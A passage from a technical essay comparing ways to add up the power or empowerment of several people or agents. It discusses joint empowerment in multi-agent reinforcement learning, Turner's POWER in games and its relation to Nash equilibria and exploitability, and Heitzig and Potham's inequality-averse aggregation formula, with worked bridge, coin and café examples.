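The term "joint empowerment" appears in work on training teams of artificial agents. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) wanted to stop agents that train together from relying on their partners' habits instead of reacting to what the partners do. They first considered rewarding transfer empowerment, the potential influence of one agent's action on another agent's next action. Because the number of pairs of agents grows with the square of the team's size, they proposed joint empowerment as a substitute that needs less computation.

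They state without proof that joint empowerment is an upper bound on each member's own empowerment. The proof is short. Whatever rule Ben follows, Ana's test actions and his replies together make up one possible behaviour of the group. The state reveals at least as much about both actions as about Ana's alone, and joint empowerment is the maximum over all behaviours of the group. So

I(A; S) ≤ I(A, B; S) ≤ joint empowerment

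and the bound holds for fixed, hostile and self-interested partners alike.

The maximum must include correlated actions, or one person's empowerment can exceed the pair's. With the red and green lamp, two people who choose independently reach 0.5 bits together, but if Ben sees Ana's choice and copies it, she has 1 bit alone. Van der Heiden and colleagues' agents act at the same moment, so none can copy another within a step.

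Joint empowerment is an upper limit on each member's empowerment, but the sum of the members' empowerments can exceed it, as with the 2 bits on the bridge. High joint empowerment also doesn't guarantee that any particular member has any. If a machine can either give Ana and Ben 1 bit each over separate outcomes, or give Ben 3 bits and Ana none, joint empowerment is higher in the second case.

In the experiments, adding joint empowerment to the team's reward improved results. Three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding:

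| Training | Collisions | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard centralised method | 53.3% | 80.5% |
| With transfer empowerment | 43.3% | 89.9% |
| With joint empowerment | 13.3% | 95.9% |

In a simulation of three cars that had to avoid each other at junctions, collisions fell from 12.7 to 5.6 per cent, and the share of time off the road fell by almost half. Van der Heiden and colleagues attribute the improvement to the cars learning to give way early, because joint empowerment is low where agents have little room to manoeuvre. They didn't test the agents with unfamiliar partners, such as people, where the brittleness they wanted to fix would matter most. The tasks were also fully cooperative, with one reward for the team, so it made no difference which member held the influence.

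Yang and colleagues cite this work for the objective they tried as a remedy for harm to bystanders, which they also call joint empowerment. But their objective is the sum of the user's and the bystander's effective empowerment, not the capacity of the two as one agent. Their algorithm estimates both figures with everybody making independent, uniformly random first moves. By the inequality, the sum is therefore a lower limit on the information that the two first moves jointly carry into the two final positions. An assistant that raises the sum raises this lower limit on the pair's joint influence, at least as long as people move at random.

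Yang and colleagues weight the two people equally and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. They add that the method may not scale to many bystanders, because the assistant would need information about what each one can do.

### What a sum of bits means

When people don't affect each other, the sum of their empowerment is a capacity, and a planner can read it as the logarithm of the number of joint results. Four options for Ana and four for Ben make sixteen joint results, or 4 bits. Because adding logarithms means multiplying options, eight options for Ana and two for Ben also make 4 bits, and so do sixteen for Ana and one for Ben. Giving a second option to somebody who had only one adds as much to the sum as raising somebody else from 500 options to 1,000. An added option therefore raises the sum more when it goes to someone who has few, but an added bit raises it by the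 same amount whoever gets it. The additivity is a property of the channels and would hold even if both belonged to one person.

Even if the sum is not treated as a capacity, it can mislead comparisons. Suppose a planner can build either the shared bridge or two separate ferries, each of which fails to cross one time in twenty. By the fixed-policy formula, each ferry gives its passenger 0.86 bits, and since the ferries are independent, their sum and joint empowerment are both 1.71 bits. If the planner assumes that nobody else is using the bridge, the bridge's sum is 2 bits, so it scores higher than the ferries. It scores lower by joint empowerment, which is 1.585 bits, and also if the planner assumes that the other person tosses a coin, which reduces the bridge's sum to 0.64 bits. Assuming that others stay out of the way therefore favours whatever people have to share, because no individual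 figure includes the conflict over it.

Such a total can still serve as an index. An analyst who wants to know how much influence people have on average, each in the situation they actually face, can add the figures and divide by the number of people, as with incomes. Two people who each have 1 bit because the other happens to stay at home have an average of 1 bit, but this average doesn't measure what they could do all at once. The analyst has to state which of the two is being measured, because the choice affects what a machine that maximises the number will do. A machine told to raise the average with everybody else's behaviour held fixed gains nothing by building a second bridge, since both people already score the maximum.

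Heitzig and Potham require yet another kind of additivity for goal-based power, which concerns one person in two unrelated situations. Empowerment has the same property, as the example of Ana's two days at the bridge showed. Neither fact settles whether the power of two people may be added.

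## Adding goal-based figures

An analyst can also add up goal-based figures. These figures are rewards or chances of success, so the inequalities for bits no longer apply. But the analyst may still have computed one person's figure by assuming that the others act differently from how their own figures were computed. There is a theorem about the total for one goal-based measure, Turner's POWER.

### POWER in a game

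Alex Turner first defined POWER for an agent that is alone in its world. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) takes the value an agent could obtain by pursuing a goal as well as possible and averages it over a range of goals. Jacob Stavrianos and Turner extended the idea to several players in a forum post, *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), under the user names midco and TurnTrout.

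Turner first considered a worst-case measure, the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts, but decided that it wasn't quite right. For a lone agent, the situation to evaluate is its current state. In a game where everybody chooses once, he argues, the situation is what the other players do, so the analyst should fix a policy profile and ask how well each player could do against it.

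The setting is a Bayesian game, and a player's private type stands for their goal. Let R_i(t, a) be the reward that player i expects from action a when their type is t and the others follow the profile. Then

POWER of i = average over t of max over a of R_i(t, a)

A player's own policy doesn't appear in this formula. Someone who starts to play better keeps the same POWER, but may lower their opponents' POWER.

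Suppose Ana and Ben each want either to cross the bridge or to stay put, independently and with equal probability, and getting what they want is worth 1 to each. If Ben goes with probability p, Ana can cross with probability 1 − p when she wants to, and she can always stay. Her POWER is ½(1 − p) + ½ = 1 − p/2. If both always wait, each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2. But a quarter of the time both want to cross and only one can, so no arrangement could give them an average total above 1.75.

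### The theorem

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. In chess, for example, c = 0 if a win counts 1 and a loss −1. Stavrianos and Turner prove that in such a game the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium.

1. Take one player with one type. Their policy may mix several actions, and the best action is worth at least as much as the average over the mixture.
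2. Average both sides over the player's types. The larger side becomes the player's POWER, and the smaller side becomes the reward they expect if everybody, including them, follows the profile.
3. Add up over all players. The expected rewards add up to c, so total POWER is at least c.
4. The two sides are equal only if, for every player and type, each action that the policy uses is a best response. That is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

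Only step 3 assumes that the game is constant-sum. In any other game, the same argument shows that total POWER is at least the players' total expected reward, and that the two are equal if and only if the players are at an equilibrium. Consistent with this, *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, a later post by Stavrianos, remarks that a player's POWER at an equilibrium equals their expected reward.

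On the bridge, the two people are at an equilibrium if each goes when they want to cross and otherwise waits. Each then has a POWER of 0.75, and the total of 1.5 is also what they get between them on average. If both always wait, their POWER adds up to 2, but they get only 1 between them. Goal-based figures can therefore be added safely at an equilibrium, in the sense that the total is what people actually get on average. It needn't be the most they could get, since a rule about who goes first would give the pair 1.75.

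If the players' types are independent, each player's "range of goals" in the constant-sum version contains only one goal. Ana's type can change while Ben's stays the same, and the rewards then keep the same sum only if hers don't change. For goals to vary in a constant-sum game, the players' goals must vary together, for instance if Ben always wants the opposite of what Ana wants.

### Matching pennies

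In this coin game, let Ana win if the two sides match and Ben win if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, so c = 0. Each has only one goal, and their POWER is the best they could do against the other's policy.

| Assumption | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both toss their coins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana always shows heads, Ben tosses | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
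| Each faces an opponent who moves second | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Tossing is the only equilibrium, and the total there is 0, as the theorem requires. When both always show heads, Ana wins every time. Ben is making a mistake, since he could win every time by showing tails. His POWER includes that win, and Ana's POWER includes the win she gets because he doesn't show tails. This is what Stavrianos and Turner mean when they say that the lost reward is "double-counted".

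In a constant-sum game, total POWER equals c plus what game theorists call exploitability, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay as they are. Exploitability is never negative and is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, so Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, search for equilibria by minimizing it.

The players couldn't collect the excess together. *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty* (2025) similarly warns that a gap function built from work by Nikaido and Isoda in 1955 doesn't measure how much the total would improve if everybody switched at once. If Ana and Ben both show heads and then both move to their best responses, Ana stays with heads, Ben switches to tails, and Ben wins. The total reward is still 0, not 2.

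The −2 in the last row of the table is below c, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to figures that share a policy profile. Each figure in that row is a worst case of the kind Turner had first considered, where the opponent sees the player's coin and beats it. Ben moves after Ana in her calculation and before her in his, so no single policy profile underlies both figures. In an actual game where Ben moves second, he has 1, Ana has −1, and the total is 0 again. Turner leaves the question of who moves first out of the project, though he grants that a driver in Chicken who tears off the steering wheel, so that the other has to swerve, has a kind of power.

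### Is the result obvious?

In the comments on the post by midco and TurnTrout, adamShimi wrote that the theorem formalises the "pretty obvious" idea that if one player in a constant-sum game plays better, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that it hadn't been obvious to him. He had expected total POWER to be constant in such games under every profile, and at first didn't believe the theorem when Stavrianos proposed it. He was excited that he could prove, using a definition that matches the one for a single agent, that when people's goals conflict, one person's gain in power must at some point be another's loss.

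adamShimi then noticed that he had misread the definition. He had taken POWER to measure whether a player will win, when it measures how well the player could do if everything else stayed fixed. He became somewhat more enthusiastic, but pointed out that the analyst now has to find out what the other players will actually do. This seems the more serious objection. The proof takes four lines, whereas working out the profile is the problem that every assumption in the earlier sections was meant to solve.

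Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, disliked that total POWER is higher when everybody plays worse. He suggested measuring "useful power", a player's share of the total. Turner objected that this would make a changing quantity look constant. The shares also depend on where the analyst puts the zero. Suppose Ana always shows heads and Ben tosses his coin. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, their POWER is 0.5 and 1, and Ana's share is a third. If a win counts 2 and a loss 1, the game is the same, but their POWER is 1.5 and 2, and Ana's share is three sevenths.

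### When everybody wants the same thing

Games in which all players receive identical rewards are the opposite extreme from constant-sum games. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that total POWER in these games equals the sum of the most each player could get if they also chose everyone else's actions.

This fails in a simple coordination game. Ana and Ben each choose to go to a café or a station. Both get 2 if they meet at the café, 1 if they meet at the station, and 0 if they miss each other. Each person's best case is 2, so the best cases add up to 4.

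| What they do | Ana's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total | Reward they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to the café | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Both go to the station | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana goes to the café, Ben to the station | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Both going to the station is an equilibrium, since anyone who went to the café alone would get nothing. If both habitually go there, total POWER is 2, half the conjectured total. The conjecture holds if they choose the best combination of actions, which may be the intended assumption.

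In the third row, they miss each other and get nothing, yet their total POWER is higher than when they meet at the station. Each POWER figure is calculated as if the other person stays put while the one being measured corrects the mistake. If both corrected it at once, they would swap places and miss each other again.

The game is also an exception to the more general principle that Stavrianos and Turner call power-scarcity, the idea that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. Ana and Ben both gain when they change their habit from the station to the café. In reply to a question, Stavrianos called the principle a conjecture outside the cases studied.

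### Averaging over other people's goals

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 measure also assumes that other people pursue goals, but it averages over the goals they might have, so the analyst doesn't have to know their actual goals.

In the bridge example, with rational people, ζ = 2 and no discounting, Ben goes when he wants to cross, which is half the time. So Ana's chance of success is ½ if her goal is to be across and 1 if her goal is to stay. This gives her 0.32 bits, the same as when Ben tosses a coin. Ben also has 0.32 bits.

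Ana's figure comes from a hypothetical situation in which she definitely wants to cross and Ben may or may not want to. Ben's comes from one with the roles reversed. If both want to cross, both go and neither gets across, rather than each having a 50 per cent chance.

Adding the figures makes this worse, because adding logarithms multiplies the chances. The sum of 0.64 bits is what we get from scoring every pair of goals by the product of the two individual chances, as if Ana's success had nothing to do with Ben's:

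| Ana's goal | Ben's goal | Product of individual chances | Chance that both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| across | across | ¼ | 0 |
| across | not across | ½ | 1 |
| not across | across | ½ | 1 |
| not across | not across | 1 | 1 |

The squares of the third column add up to 1.5625, and log₂ 1.5625 = 0.64. The squares of the last column add up to 3, and log₂ 3 = 1.585. This second number is the pair's collective power, which Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote. It measures how well the group as a whole can attain each of its joint goals. Ana and Ben can reach it without coordinating, since each only has to pursue their own half of the joint goal. If each had their own bridge, the last two columns would be identical, and the sum and the collective power would both be 2 bits.

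Averaging over goals does avoid one mistake of summing empowerment, which could give Cohen's locked room the same total as the room that everybody can leave. Suppose that each of the ten people in the locked room is equally likely to want to leave or to stay, and that those who try to leave have equal chances of getting the key. Someone who wants to leave succeeds with probability about 0.2, so each person's power is log₂(1.04) = 0.06 bits. The total is 0.56 bits, against 10 bits for the other room.

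But the result depends on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals may come in many more variations than others. If Ben's list counts crossing on foot, at a run and by bicycle as three goals, he goes three quarters of the time. Ana's power falls to 0.09 bits, and Ben's rises to 0.81 because each variant adds to his sum.

### A formula that protects the weakest

Heitzig and Potham don't add people's power. Their formula for a population's present power is

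P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h)

where I_h is the power of person h in bits and ξ > 0 sets the aversion to inequality. Each person contributes a term that is 1 if they have no power and shrinks towards 0 as they gain more. Someone who already has a lot therefore adds hardly anything by getting still more.

They reject a sum mainly because they worry about people losing power, and a robot that maximised a sum would be free to concentrate it. Three of their axioms rule the sum out. Adding an all-powerful person must leave P unchanged, but would make a sum infinite. Transferring power from a stronger to a weaker person, without reversing their order, must raise P, but would not change a sum. Some losses must be too great for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up for, but in a sum a large enough gain offsets any loss. The exponential form follows once they also require that a delay which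 discounts all capabilities equally never changes which of two situations ranks higher.

With ξ = 1, the formula and the sum compare as follows:

| Ana | Ben | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | −0.68 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The first row is the shared bridge. The second adds the sign that gives Ana priority. Ben loses nothing by obeying the sign, because without it he would have met her in the middle on the days when she goes. If Ana has 4 bits and Ben has none, the sum is twice what it is when they have 1 bit each, but P is lower.

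Corollary 4.1 in the paper generalises that comparison. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no increase in the power of k other people, each starting at 1 bit, can make up for reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0. Before the change, the k + 1 people contribute 2^(−ξ) each, which is at most 1 in total. Afterwards, the person who lost everything contributes 1 and the others contribute a positive amount, so the total has risen and P has fallen.

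The strength of this protection depends on ξ and on how many people gain. With ξ = 1, the gains of one other person can't outweigh the loss of someone's last bit, but the gains of two can. If two people rise from 1 bit to 3 bits each while a third loses their last bit, the terms add up to 1.25 instead of 1.5, and P rises. With ξ = 4, the gains of 15 others can't outweigh the loss, and protecting against the gains of a million takes a ξ of about 20. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham recommended a ξ of at least 1 to protect a person's last bit, and gave 1 as an example. A ξ of 1 seems too low for a robot that serves a town.

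The formula also doesn't treat a person's last bit specially. Because it depends on differences in bits, it works the same way when everyone has 20 bits, or about a million options each. With ξ = 1, if one of two such people loses half of their options, no gain to the other can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights. That is a good reason to protect someone's only choice, but hardly a reason to protect half of someone's million options.

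P can't be compared between groups of different sizes, because adding a person lowers it unless that person is infinitely powerful. For example, P is 0 for two people with 1 bit each and −2.32 for ten. Heitzig and Potham interpret negative values as disempowerment and expect the method to raise problems of population ethics when applied on a very large scale.

### Additivity for one person only

One of the axioms requires P to add up across two unrelated situations, as individual power does, but only for populations of one. The axiom holds there because P for a single person is ξ · I. Heitzig and Potham say that the nonlinearity in their formula makes it impossible to demand this for several people.

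For example, suppose that ξ = 1 and that Ana and Ben each have 1 bit of power in one situation and 1 bit in another. P is 0 in each situation, so if P were additive, it would be 0 for the two together. But each person has 2 bits in the combined situation, so P is −log₂(¼ + ¼) = 1. When n people have equal power, P is that power minus log₂ n. Adding the P values for two situations subtracts log₂ n twice, whereas calculating P for the combined situation subtracts it once. With one person, log₂ n is 0, so P is additive.

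Additivity would also defeat the purpose when people's power is unequal. If Ana has 2 bits at work and none at home, and Ben has none at work and 2 bits at home, P is −0.32 in each place, for a sum of −0.64. Across both places, each person has 2 bits and P is 1. A robot that added the two values would treat each place as having an inequality to correct, although Ana and Ben have equal power overall.

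The footnote on collective power suggests computing the power of every group, including groups of one, and basing P on all of these figures, so that P includes what people can do together. Heitzig and Potham don't develop the idea. In the bridge example, this would mean combining 0.32, 0.32 and 1.585 bits. Ten people already form 1,023 groups, and the analyst would have to decide how much a large group's power should count when a member has almost none.
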